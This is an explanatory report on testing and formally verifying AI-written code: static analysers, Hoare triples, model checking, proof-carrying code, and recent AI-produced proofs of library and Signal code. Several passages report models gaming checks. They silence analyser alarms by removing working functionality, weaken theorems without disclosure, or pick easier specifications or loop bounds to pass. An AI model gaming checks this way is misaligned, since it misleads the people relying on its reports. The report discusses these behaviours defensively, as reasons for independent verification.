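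Pass rates also varied widely by type of flaw, so the average depends on which flaws are tested. In the July report, models passed 87% of tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% on SQL injection. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, and 12% on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records. Veracode attributes the low scores to models being bad at following data through a program. False alarms could also explain them, because scanners have to follow the data too and will wrongly flag code if they fail to recognise a program's own safety check. The two explanations can't be told apart without independent labels.

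Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the difficulty. When CodeQL found no cases of six kinds of flaw, Morkonda and colleagues asked GPT-4o, one of the seven tools whose code they were testing, to look for them. GPT-4o accounted for 436 of the study's 995 reported vulnerabilities.

### Giving the analyser's alarms to the model

Circular scoring becomes more misleading when the model has seen the scanner's output, because it can change the code until the alarms stop. Lunghi and colleagues measured this effect. In their Steering method, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If Semgrep raises an alarm, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alarm and advice to the model's instructions, and lets the model continue. The instructions tell the model to ignore advice that conflicts with the task.

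On RiskyPy, a separate language model judged whether each finished program worked and whether it was secure:

| Model | Works | Secure | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 96.3% → 82.2% | 54.3% → 77.6% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% → 62.6% | 42.0% → 56.6% | 34.7% → 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 72.6% → 57.5% | 47.9% → 57.5% | 31.5% → 28.8% |

All three models wrote more programs that were secure but fewer that worked, and only DeepSeek improved overall. Much of that gain may not have needed an analyser, because when DeepSeek simply criticised and rewrote its own code, 63.5% of its programs were both working and secure. That took more than ten times as many tokens as Steering, though, so the analyser's main advantage was that it saved tokens.

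The outcome depended on how much the model had to change. One rule flags Python's standard XML reader, which programmers can usually just swap for a safer one. Another flags `eval`, and removing it often requires redesigning the code around it. When the `eval` rule interrupted DeepSeek, Steering produced a working and secure program in 21 of 33 cases and broke none. With the larger Qwen model, it succeeded in 2 of 63 cases and broke 23.

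A false alarm can do more damage when a model acts on it than when it reaches a human programmer, who may ignore it. BaxBench's tasks require an open network setting that Semgrep warns about, and the models removed it in 79 of the 83 cases where the rule fired and the program would otherwise have worked. For DeepSeek, the share of applications that the researchers could exploit fell from 32% to 22%, but the share that worked also fell, from 66% to 48%. Some applications were safe only because nobody could connect to them. The share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

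Lunghi and colleagues also scored the RiskyPy programs in two ways. They tested four methods of using analyser alarms on each of three models, making twelve comparisons. All twelve showed a significant gain in working, secure programs when "secure" meant that Semgrep and Bandit raised no alarm, but only two did when the separate judge assessed security. A team that used the same analysers to guide and grade the model would therefore have reported ten significant gains that the separate judge did not confirm.

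That judge is also imperfect. Two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs and agreed on only 33, and the judge matched them on 28 of those. The experiment also used single files and models that could not run their own code. Stronger coding agents might handle a false alarm better.

In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini feedback after it had finished writing its programs and allowed it up to five rounds of repairs. Hidden tests measured whether the results were both correct and secure. With CodeQL's feedback, CodeQL's own pass rate rose by 5.0 percentage points and the hidden test score by 6.7, so CodeQL's pass rate did not overstate the improvement, though CodeQL found little to improve. When a language model read the code and gave the feedback, it reported a gain of 16.0 points, but the hidden test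 score did not change.

Their own system, FALCON, raised the hidden score from 61.3% to 86.6%. It runs attacks on the program and shows the model a record of any that succeed. The record includes the specific input and its harmful effect, which gives the model more information than a warning that a line matches a rule. Like any test, FALCON can reveal only the flaws that its attacks trigger.

### Which flaws the tools catch and which they miss

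The tools are most dependable when a flaw is a particular function call or setting. The high recall on RiskyPy comes largely from such cases: `eval`, unsafe XML readers, commands passed to the operating system as text, and `pickle`, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. CodeQL also found 82 passwords and keys written directly into the programs Morkonda and colleagues collected, and many web applications left in a debugging mode that can let an outsider run code. The alarms still need checking, because whether such a call is dangerous depends on where its input comes from.

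Results are mixed for injection and similar flaws, where untrusted data has to travel through the program. In the same collection, CodeQL found 66 cases of path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. It has a query for SQL injection but reported no cases, while GPT-4o reported 51. Nobody established which was right for each program. CodeQL may have reported none because many of the programs were short fragments that didn't show where the untrusted data came in, so it had no source to start from. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed seven path traversals in programs that Bandit and Semgrep had passed, so a tool that has a rule for a flaw can still miss some cases.

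The tools missed other flaws because they had no effective rules for them. Bandit and Semgrep reported no weak password hashing in the 1,355 programs, but the attacks confirmed nine cases. Toolmakers could reduce this gap with a rule that lists the hashing functions that are too fast to protect passwords. Overflows in the size of a memory request are harder to detect, because the tool has to work out how large a number can become, and a rule that flagged every multiplication would raise many false alarms.

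Missing authorisation is even harder for static analysers to detect. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed six cases in programs with clean reports, and neither tool flagged any case of it in the whole collection.

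## How does a machine-checked proof rule out a flaw?

Static analysers have trouble with flaws that depend on how large a number can become, such as the overflow in the invoice service. A machine-checked proof can rule out such a flaw for every possible number, but somebody has to state exactly what the program must do and supply the proof in a form that a machine can check.

### Hoare triples

Most program proofs build on a notation that Hoare introduced in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Today people write it as {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple. C is a piece of program. The precondition P is what must be true before C runs, and the postcondition Q is what will be true if C finishes. For example,

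{x ≥ 0} x = x + 1 {x ≥ 1}

means that if x is at least 0 before the program adds 1, it is at least 1 afterwards.

Hoare gave a rule for each basic kind of statement. His rule for assignments works backwards from the postcondition. If the postcondition of `x = x + 1` is x ≥ 1, the rule replaces x in it with x + 1. This gives x + 1 ≥ 1, so x ≥ 0 must be true before the assignment runs. For a longer program, one carries the condition back through each statement, starting with the last. The rules only rearrange formulas, so a computer can apply them.

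### Proving that the invoice fits

In the invoice function, `strcpy` copies the text at `row` into `record`, which has room for 256 bytes. Let *n* be the number of characters in the text, not counting the zero byte that marks its end. The triple for the copy is:

- **P:** `row` points to a text of *n* characters and a zero byte, stored outside `record`, with *n* ≥ 0.
- **C:** `strcpy(record, row);`
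- **Q:** `record` holds the same text, and nothing outside its 256 bytes has changed.

The copy fills positions 0 to *n* of `record`, because the zero byte goes in after the *n* characters. The valid positions are 0 to 255. Q therefore holds only if *n* is at most 255, and P has to guarantee this. The formula that remains to be proved is the verification condition:

for every *n* ≥ 0, *n* ≤ 255.

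This is false. If the invoice has 300 characters, the last write goes to position 300, which is 45 bytes past the end of the buffer. The proof attempt has failed, but it has produced an input that triggers the flaw.

Now suppose the agent adds a length check:

```c
if (strlen(row) >= sizeof record)
    return send_error(req, 500);
strcpy(record, row);
```

Here `strlen(row)` is *n* and `sizeof record` is 256, so the program reaches the copy only when *n* ≥ 256 is false. The verification condition becomes:

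for every *n* ≥ 0, if *n* < 256, then *n* ≤ 255.

This is true of every whole number, so no invoice can overflow the buffer. If the agent had typed `>` instead of `>=`, the condition would have been "if *n* ≤ 256, then *n* ≤ 255", which fails only when *n* is exactly 256. A test with a 300-character invoice would have missed that mistake, because the faulty check still correctly rejects an invoice that long.

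The derivation so far depends on a description of what `strcpy` does. Proving the description itself means looking at the loop inside, which works roughly like this:

```c
size_t i = 0;
while (row[i] != '\0') {
    record[i] = row[i];
    i = i + 1;
}
record[i] = '\0';
```

A proof can't go through this loop one trip at a time, because the number of trips depends on *n*. Hoare's rule for loops instead requires an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every trip. A suitable one here is 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*:

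1. Before the loop, *i* is 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the loop continues, `row[i]` is not the zero byte, so *i* is not *n* and must be less than *n*. After the program adds 1, *i* is still at most *n*.
3. When the loop ends, `row[i]` is the zero byte, so *i* equals *n*.

Every write inside the loop therefore lands below position *n*, and the final write lands at *n*. The length check ensures that *n* is at most 255. Proving that the copy is also accurate requires adding to the invariant that the first *i* characters of the two texts match.

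Hoare pointed out two limits of his rules. First, a triple guarantees its postcondition only if the program finishes, so a service stuck in an endless loop satisfies any postcondition. Many modern verifiers therefore also require a quantity that decreases on every pass through the loop and can't decrease forever, which here is *n* − *i*. Second, computer arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic. When a number grows too large, a machine may stop, keep the largest number it can hold, or wrap round to zero, and a proof must be based on what the machine actually does. The undersized memory requests that COBALT looked for arise when numbers wrap round.

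### Three families of tool

Few people write out such derivations by hand. The tools that produce or check them fall into three families, which differ in how much work they leave to the author:

| Family | What the author supplies | What a success covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checkers, such as CBMC and ESBMC | The property, assumptions about the inputs and often a limit on loops | Every permitted input, up to the limit |
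| Solver-backed verifiers, such as Dafny, Verus and Frama-C | Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants | Every input that meets the precondition |
| Proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle | The specification and a proof | Whatever the author has stated and proved |

A bounded model checker replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The result is a program without loops, which the tool can turn into one large formula. If *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on are the states the program passes through, the formula for *k* steps is

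*I*(*s*₀) ∧ *T*(*s*₀, *s*₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) ∧ (¬φ(*s*₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(*s*ₖ)).

*I* means that the program can start in *s*₀, *T* means that one state can follow another, and φ is the property that should always hold. The formula therefore describes a run that breaks the property within *k* steps. The tool passes the formula to a solver, and any values the solver finds that satisfy it describe such a run. If no such values exist, no run breaks the property within *k* steps.

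Such proofs take little effort. Each uses a harness, a short program that calls the function under examination with unspecified inputs. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 proofs in 24 open-source C and Rust projects and found that the median harness was seven lines long. The tools finished 97.2% of the proofs within the available time and memory.

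### What the bound leaves out

The original invoice function overflows only after at least 256 iterations of its copying loop. A bounded model checker that follows only 100 iterations will find no violation, although a 300-character invoice still causes the overflow. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* describes how CBMC can add an unwinding assertion after the last copy of the loop body to check that no run needs another iteration. This assertion would fail for the invoice function, showing the user that the result is incomplete.

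The loop limit is one of several choices that narrow a bounded proof. Kolyakov and colleagues found loop bounds in 54% of the proofs, assumptions about the inputs in 63%, and simplified stand-ins for other functions in 31%. In their example of an input assumption, a function adds 1 to a number that the harness assumes is below 100. The proof succeeds, but the assumption excludes the largest number the machine can hold, which is the only input that makes the addition overflow. They also found 35 harnesses whose stated property differed from what its author apparently meant. The proofs typically covered 98% of the code within their scope, but they covered a smaller share of the whole project as projects grew.

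Some tools can prove a property for runs longer than the bound. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026), a survey partly by the tool's developers, describes how ESBMC does this by combining bounded checking with *k*-induction. The tool first shows that no run breaks the property in its first *k* steps. It then shows that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. Together these prove the property for runs of any length. The proof attempt can fail even for a correct program, because without an extra invariant, the property holding for *k* steps may not imply that it holds at the next.

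### FormAI-v2 and what followed

In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) used ESBMC to check the FormAI-v2 collection, 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. The prompts combined 200 subjects with 100 styles, and the programs averaged 86 lines. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers ran ESBMC for up to 500 seconds on each of the remaining 310,531 programs. It found at least one violation in 62.07% of them and verified only 8.27%. It ran out of time on 26.99% and failed with an error on the rest.

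A small bound can be misleading. In the project's first version, in 2023, ESBMC unrolled each loop only once, so it reported success on programs that failed on a later iteration. In a comparison of settings for the second version, 538 of 1,000 sampled programs passed with loops unrolled once, but only 471 passed with *k*-induction and no fixed limit.

The 62% is a count of broken rules, and some of these matter little for security. For example, a program that adds two numbers typed by its user breaks a rule if the sum is too large to store, but other people may have no way to exploit that. The 8% that passed may also contain flaws that ESBMC does not look for. Tihanyi and colleagues explain that such tools generally cannot detect SQL injection, because it is hard to model how a database will interpret a query.

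The language models in FormAI-v2 are long out of date, and later work has been more careful about which violations count as defects. *Decalage (2026)* used ESBMC on C++ code from four small language models. The first round of tests found 123 violations, of which 27 were in the generated code. The other 96 were in ESBMC's own simplified models of the C++ library, so the study did not count them as defects in the generated code.

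Researchers have also moved from labelling existing programs to having models write both programs and the material needed to verify them. *Formal Disco (2026)* describes a system that generates large public datasets of verified programs in Dafny, Frama-C and Verus. The largest earlier public collection of Dafny programs had fewer than 800 files.

### Solver-backed verifiers and proof assistants

Solver-backed verifiers remove the loop limit by requiring invariants. Dafny is a programming language designed for this purpose, Verus works on Rust programs and Frama-C on C programs. The author of a C program writes annotations in special comments. If `n` holds the length of the invoice, the annotations for the copying loop could be:

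```c
/*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= n;
    loop assigns i, record[0 .. n];
    loop variant n - i; */
```

The middle line lists everything the loop may change, and the last gives a decreasing quantity used to prove that the loop ends. Frama-C derives the verification conditions from the code and annotations and sends them to one or more solvers. If the solvers prove them all, the result holds for invoices of every length.

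A solver may also run out of time on a condition that is true. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026) had three language models and two conventional tools annotate 355 C programs from *CASP* (Hertzberg, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2025), then used Frama-C with four solvers to try to prove the annotations. On GPT-5.2's annotations, one solver timed out 272 times and another only 8 times, on nearly the same programs. A timeout may therefore reflect the choice of solver more than a fault in the program.

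The solvers proved about 82% of the conditions from GPT-5.2's annotations on average, and 99% of those from a Frama-C component that checks only for run-time errors. Annotations that demand little of a program are easier to prove, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the component's annotations were better.

Proof assistants can handle almost any property that can be stated mathematically, including ones that solvers can't decide automatically. The user builds a proof from small steps, often with help from automated procedures, and a proof checker confirms each step. This used to take a lot of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs (2026)*, an essay by a verification researcher, the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. AI models have cut the human effort sharply, and one coding agent wrote a 7,800-line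 proof about a compiler for the researcher in about four days.

### Why an untrusted author may write the proof

Finding a proof is hard because there are many possible steps at every point, and most don't lead to a proof. Loops make it harder because someone has to find an invariant that is true after every iteration yet strong enough to imply the result.

A proof checker only compares each step with the rule cited to justify it, so it needs no such search. For the copying loop, a person or a model had to think of 0 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*, but anyone can confirm its three conditions with a little arithmetic. A wrong guess does no harm, because at least one of the conditions will fail.

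The proof's author therefore doesn't need to be careful, or even honest. Beg and colleagues describe LEMUR, a system in which a language model suggests loop invariants and ESBMC tests them. With suggestions from GPT-4, it solved 107 of 133 benchmark programs, compared with 68 for ESBMC alone. GPT-4 often makes mistakes, but if ESBMC works correctly, a bad suggestion can only waste time.

This protection covers only the proof. An untrusted author who can also choose the specification can replace it with one that is easier to meet. In bounded model checking, the loop limit and the input assumptions also need protection from the author, because an author who sets the limit to one iteration can "prove" that the invoice copy is safe. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that language models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without saying that they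 have done so.

### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, then at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the gap between finding and checking into a way to run strangers' programs safely. They wanted an operating system kernel to accept small programs from its users and run them inside itself, where they would be fast but could also corrupt the whole machine. The arrangement that Necula describes in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) has four steps:

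1. The code consumer, here the kernel, publishes a safety policy. It lists which operations are allowed and under what conditions, and gives a precondition and postcondition for the program.
2. The code producer writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy and sends both the program and the proof.
3. The consumer derives the verification condition from the program it has received and checks that the proof establishes exactly that condition.
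4. If the proof is valid, the consumer runs the program as often as it likes without checking it again.

The consumer works out for itself what the proof has to establish, so the producer can't substitute an easier theorem. Changing the program afterwards will usually change the verification condition, and the old proof will no longer be valid. If the proof is still valid, the altered program also obeys the policy. A digital signature gives a weaker assurance because it shows only who produced the program, and, as Necula observes, even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

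An example from Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, shows how the pieces fit together. The kernel keeps a table with two entries for each user, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The policy's precondition is, in simplified form:

the program may read the tag and the data, and if tag ≠ 0, it may write the data.

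A user submits a program that reads both entries, adds 1 to the data and writes the result back unless the tag is zero. Working backwards through its instructions gives this verification condition:

the program may read the tag and the data, and if tag ≠ 0, it may write the data.

This condition follows directly from the precondition. If the user removes the tag test, the program always writes the data, so the condition becomes "the program may write the data", whatever the tag is. The precondition doesn't imply that, so no valid proof exists and the kernel rejects the program.

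Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, programs that pick out particular messages from a computer's network traffic. When it needed no human help, their theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof. The kernel's checker, about five pages of C code, took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check it. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those of the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran. After 1,200 messages, or just over a second of traffic on a busy network at the time, one filter had saved as much time as checking its proof had taken.

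These filters were easy cases because none was longer than 47 instructions and none contained a loop. Even so, a person sometimes had to add a fact about arithmetic to the theorem prover. Necula doubted that the same way of finding proofs would scale to programs of realistic size and suggested that compilers should generate the proofs as they translated the code. AI models can also produce proofs, and the division of labour suits coding agents well, with the agent as the producer and the company with the invoice service as the consumer. The company would have to trust its own policy and the checker, which can have faults, but not the agent.

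### Which security properties can a proof cover?

Necula and Lee's filters had to obey rules about which memory addresses they could read and which they could write. The rule against overflowing `record` is also a memory-safety rule. Appel and Felten (2001) extended proof-carrying code to a much wider variety of security policies.

Access policies govern who may do what. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express access control as the condition that, at every step of a run, the requester of an operation holds the rights it needs. The invoice service's ownership rule is one such policy. A policy can also restrict the order of events, for example by forbidding a program to send anything over the network after it has read a file.

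One bad run is enough to show that a program breaks a memory rule or one of these access policies. If Alice receives Bob's invoice, a record of that request proves the violation. Clarkson and Schneider use the term "trace property" for any property that can be judged by looking at each run separately. A trace is the sequence of states in a run.

Information flow, meaning what people can learn from a program, is not a trace property. Suppose the agent fixes the missing authorisation by adding an ownership check. If Alice asks for invoice 1042 and it belongs to Bob, the service now returns error 403 ("forbidden"). If no such invoice exists, it still returns error 404 ("not found"). The service never gives Alice anyone else's invoice, so every run obeys the ownership rule. But Alice can learn which invoices exist by trying one number after another.

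Neither reply reveals this on its own. A service that returned 403 for every number Alice doesn't own would tell her nothing about Bob. The leak becomes visible only when one compares two runs in which Alice sends the same request and has the same invoices, but Bob's invoices differ. If her replies differ too, information about Bob has reached her. The rule against such leaks is therefore about pairs of runs:

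for any two runs *t* and *t*′, if everything Alice supplies or may already see is the same in both, then the replies she receives are also the same.

Clarkson and Schneider call such rules hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, and a program satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, because whether one run is acceptable may depend on which other runs the program can produce. Some hyperproperties involve more than two runs. For instance, if a system splits a secret into *k* parts, a policy may forbid it to reveal all *k* parts across several runs, even if each run reveals only one.

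A standard program verifier can still prove many rules about pairs of runs, by a method called self-composition. One makes a second copy of the program, P′, and gives every variable in it a new name. Running P and then P′ as one program produces both runs, and the rule becomes an ordinary Hoare triple:

{Alice's request and invoices are the same in both copies} P; P′ {reply = reply′}

The proof fails for the repaired invoice service because, if Bob has an invoice 1042 in the first copy but not in the second, the first replies 403 and the second 404. Returning 404 in both cases removes the difference. The triple covers only the replies of programs that finish, so Alice might still learn something from how long the service takes to answer, or from whether it answers at all. The method also doubles the amount of code the verifier has to reason about. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*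 (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys more specialised languages and procedures for such rules.

If a program satisfies a trace property, so does any new version that can do only some of the things the old one could. This is not always true of hyperproperties, although it is commonly assumed when verified programs are changed. Clarkson and Schneider give an example from information flow. A program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. It satisfies the rule that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because the possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the old one could not have done, but it breaks the rule because its output always reveals the secret.

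## How much real software can now be proved free of given flaws?

Until recently, few real programs came with a proof, because experts needed years to write one. The best-known exception is the seL4 kernel, whose proof took 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At the same rate, the Airbus A340's 132,000 lines of flight-control software would have taken about 300 person-years. The seL4 proof took so much work partly because it covers so much. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that it establishes that the kernel does exactly what its specification requires for every input, whereas the static analyzer Astrée showed only that the Airbus program has no run-time errors.

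Verifying two much smaller pieces of code, both cryptographic algorithms in Amazon's AWS LibCrypto library, still took experienced engineers about nine person-months, according to *Formally verifying industry cryptography* (2022). The paper recommends saving such proofs for the most critical threats to a system.

Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would reduce the work of proving software correct, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that manage money on a blockchain. The borrow checker rejects unsafe references to memory, as Rust's compiler does. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that the work took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced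 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

In the other project, Theorem, a verification start-up, had AI models translate the 1,276 statements in a textbook on machine-checked proof and prove the translations faithful. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, the models handled 97% of the statements on their own. People spent about two days on six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.5 person-years for the proofs alone.

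Both projects worked with unusually tidy code, but much of the software that attackers target is older C code written without proof in mind.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an attempt with Theorem to prove properties of such code. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs and report any that make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries.

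Suppose the company with the invoice service moves the copying code into a function called `copy_invoice`. A fuzz test for it could look like this:

```c
int fuzz_copy(const char *data, size_t size)
{
    char *row = make_text(data, size);
    copy_invoice(row);
    free(row);
    return 0;
}
```

`make_text` reserves memory, copies the generated bytes into it and adds a zero byte. The fuzzer calls `fuzz_copy` repeatedly with different data. When the length check is mistyped as `>` instead of `>=`, only a text of exactly 256 characters overflows the buffer, and the fuzzer might never try that length.

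The test passes on one input if the program exits normally. To turn it into a theorem, one states the same thing about every input at once:

for every input *x* shorter than 64 MB, the run of the compiled test on *x* exits normally.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmers wrote into the code and expected always to hold). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved theorems of this form for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries. An entry point is a function like `fuzz_copy`, through which the fuzzer calls the library. Rocq's proof checker confirmed that each proof established the intended property. The project took a few weeks.

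Using existing tests meant that nobody had to write a new specification for each of the 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the conversion as automatic. The tests also kept Claude from choosing an easier theorem, since they were written before the proofs.

The example also shows why such a theorem needs a statement about how much memory is available. If the computer has none left, `make_text` may return a null pointer and the next line may crash. Anthropic's model of the computer gives each program a fixed amount of memory.

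### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Claude's proofs are about the instructions that a compiler produces from C code, in this case for RISC-V, an openly published processor design. Keles (2026) explains the advantage in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. A proof about the C code needs an exact mathematical description of the C language, and it applies to the running program only if the compiler made no mistake, but compilers have many bugs. A proof about the compiled program needs only a description of the processor, and the same description works for programs in any language. This approach also lets people verify an old library without rewriting it in a language designed for verification.

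Proofs about compiled code are longer than proofs about source code, because compiled code has lost much of the structure that makes a program easy to reason about. In C, the copying loop writes to `record[i]`, and the declaration of `record` gives its size. After compilation, the same write is an instruction that stores one byte at whatever address a register holds, with no sign that a 256-byte buffer exists. The proof has to establish where the buffer starts, say at address *b*, and show that every address the loop writes to lies between *b* and *b* + 255. It must also account for what lies next to the buffer, such as the address where the program will continue when the function ends. Routines like `strcpy` and `free` need the same treatment, because their instructions are part of the compiled program.

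The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET, or 900 times the length of seL4's. Keles puts the figure at a billion lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Since one line of C usually becomes several instructions, that is several times seL4's ratio of proof to code, for a weaker property. Writing 180 million lines would have been impossible when people wrote the proofs, but now it mostly takes computing time, since only the proof checker has to read the result.

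### What the 239 proofs leave open

Each theorem holds under conditions, and a flaw that depends on breaking one of them can still be there:

| Condition | Example of a flaw outside it |
|---|---|
| The program starts at a proved entry point | A crash in a function that the fuzz test never calls |
| The input is under 64 MB | A 32-bit counter of input bytes that wraps round at 4 GB |
| The program has a single thread | Two threads that change the same memory at the same time |
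| The compiled file contains all the library code it uses | A faulty version of another library that the program loads when it starts |
| Linux and the processor behave as in the model | A crash that follows a hardware fault |

The fourth condition matters a lot in practice. Nearly every C program relies on a C library for basic routines such as `strcpy`. The programs in the study have a small one called musl built in. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people instead run these programs on x86 or ARM processors and load a different C library, glibc, when the program starts. A user's copy therefore contains different instructions from the ones in the proof. Many overflows would appear in both versions because they come from the same C source code, so the proofs are still good evidence about that code.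 But they don't rule out flaws in glibc or mistakes by the compiler that produced the user's copy.

The proofs may also cover a newer version of the library than the one people have installed. Claude repaired bugs it found along the way, and where it had to change the code before proving a theorem, the theorem applies only to the repaired version.

The figure of 239 counts only the entry points for which Claude found a proof, so it is not a success rate. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets Claude could not prove and proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

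The largest omission is wrong behavior that doesn't crash the program. The original invoice service can send Alice Bob's invoice and keep running normally, and a successful SQL injection may not crash anything either. Keles therefore wants people to name the properties proved instead of talking about "formally verified software". When verification took years, readers could assume that experts had chosen a property worth the effort. AI has made trivial properties easy to prove, so that assumption is no longer safe.

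### Proving more than the absence of crashes

To prove that a program is correct, someone has to specify what it should do. Sometimes an existing document can serve as the specification. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard.

Google DeepMind went further with Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe proofs about `libsignal`, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. The properties include:

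- **Authentication:** an outsider can't pass as one of the people in the conversation.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** a conversation can become secure again after a theft of keys.

A person worked with an AI agent to write these requirements in Lean. Fuzz testing could not supply them, since a program can leak its keys without crashing. Other agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

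Some of the proofs are symbolic and treat encryption as unbreakable without the key. Others are computational. They treat messages as strings of bits and put an upper bound on the chance that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. Both kinds connect to the unmodified program through a description of AArch64, the instruction set of most modern phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that no earlier proof had linked security guarantees for a whole protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

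The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, and a mistake in those lines could make the result misleading. One line to trust for every 250 lines of proof is a good ratio, but 26,000 lines is three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel.

Programs are harder to verify on ordinary PCs and servers than on RISC-V machines. Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 have begun to verify programs for x86, the instruction set most PCs and servers use. These programs use the C library glibc, which often contains several versions of the same routine, such as the text-comparison routine `strcmp`, and picks one to suit the processor. Leip reports that the musl version of `strcmp` for RISC-V has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. The glibc version for Zellic's test machine has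 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. The proof had to cover this version even for a very simple program, because glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up. Before reaching its own code, a plain C program typically goes through about ten times as many different instructions on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl.

Zellic and V12 started in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October. It covers a program's run from the moment Linux loads it until it exits, and Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind for x86 with glibc. Under the theorem, every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way. The program may still crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, but the theorem limits what it can do in that case, such as what it can print. The proof also assumes the exact processor model of the test machine, and that Linux never refuses a request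 for memory. The program has a single thread and has glibc built in, which is also not how most people run software.

### Writing new code together with its proof

A company that uses coding agents also wants proofs about code that hasn't been written yet. In one way this should be easier than proving old code, because the agent can write the program in a form that suits the proof, for instance in a language that checks every write. But new code usually has no tests or published standard to turn into a specification, so someone has to write the specification too.

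AI models still rarely succeed when they have to write the specification, the program and the proof. The end-to-end task of VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark, requires all three. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one set of 687 Rust problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded 5.51% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 1.88% of the time.

Vempaty and colleagues also tried their own system, VCG, on the same problems. Its seven agents, all using Opus 4.7, divide up the task, write a specification and a program in Dafny, and repair the program until Dafny accepts it. The system then translates the program into Rust. VCG succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts (7.79%), four times the rate for Opus 4.7 alone. But Opus alone had only one attempt at each problem and no comparable chance to repair its work, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra agents helped.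 About one in seven of the programs that Dafny accepted failed hidden tests after translation.

One reason the rates are so low is that a model has to succeed at every stage:

P(success) = P(good specification) × P(correct program, given that specification) × P(valid proof, given both).

Made-up chances of 40%, 70% and 20% for the three stages multiply to 5.6%, close to GPT-5.5's score. Claude skipped the first two stages in its work on the 123 libraries, because the tests supplied the specification and the programs already existed. It also had weeks to work. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, should do better on VeriContest than the two in these results. A higher score might still mean little if a benchmark required only that a verifier accept the program, since a model can achieve that by leaving the specification almost empty.

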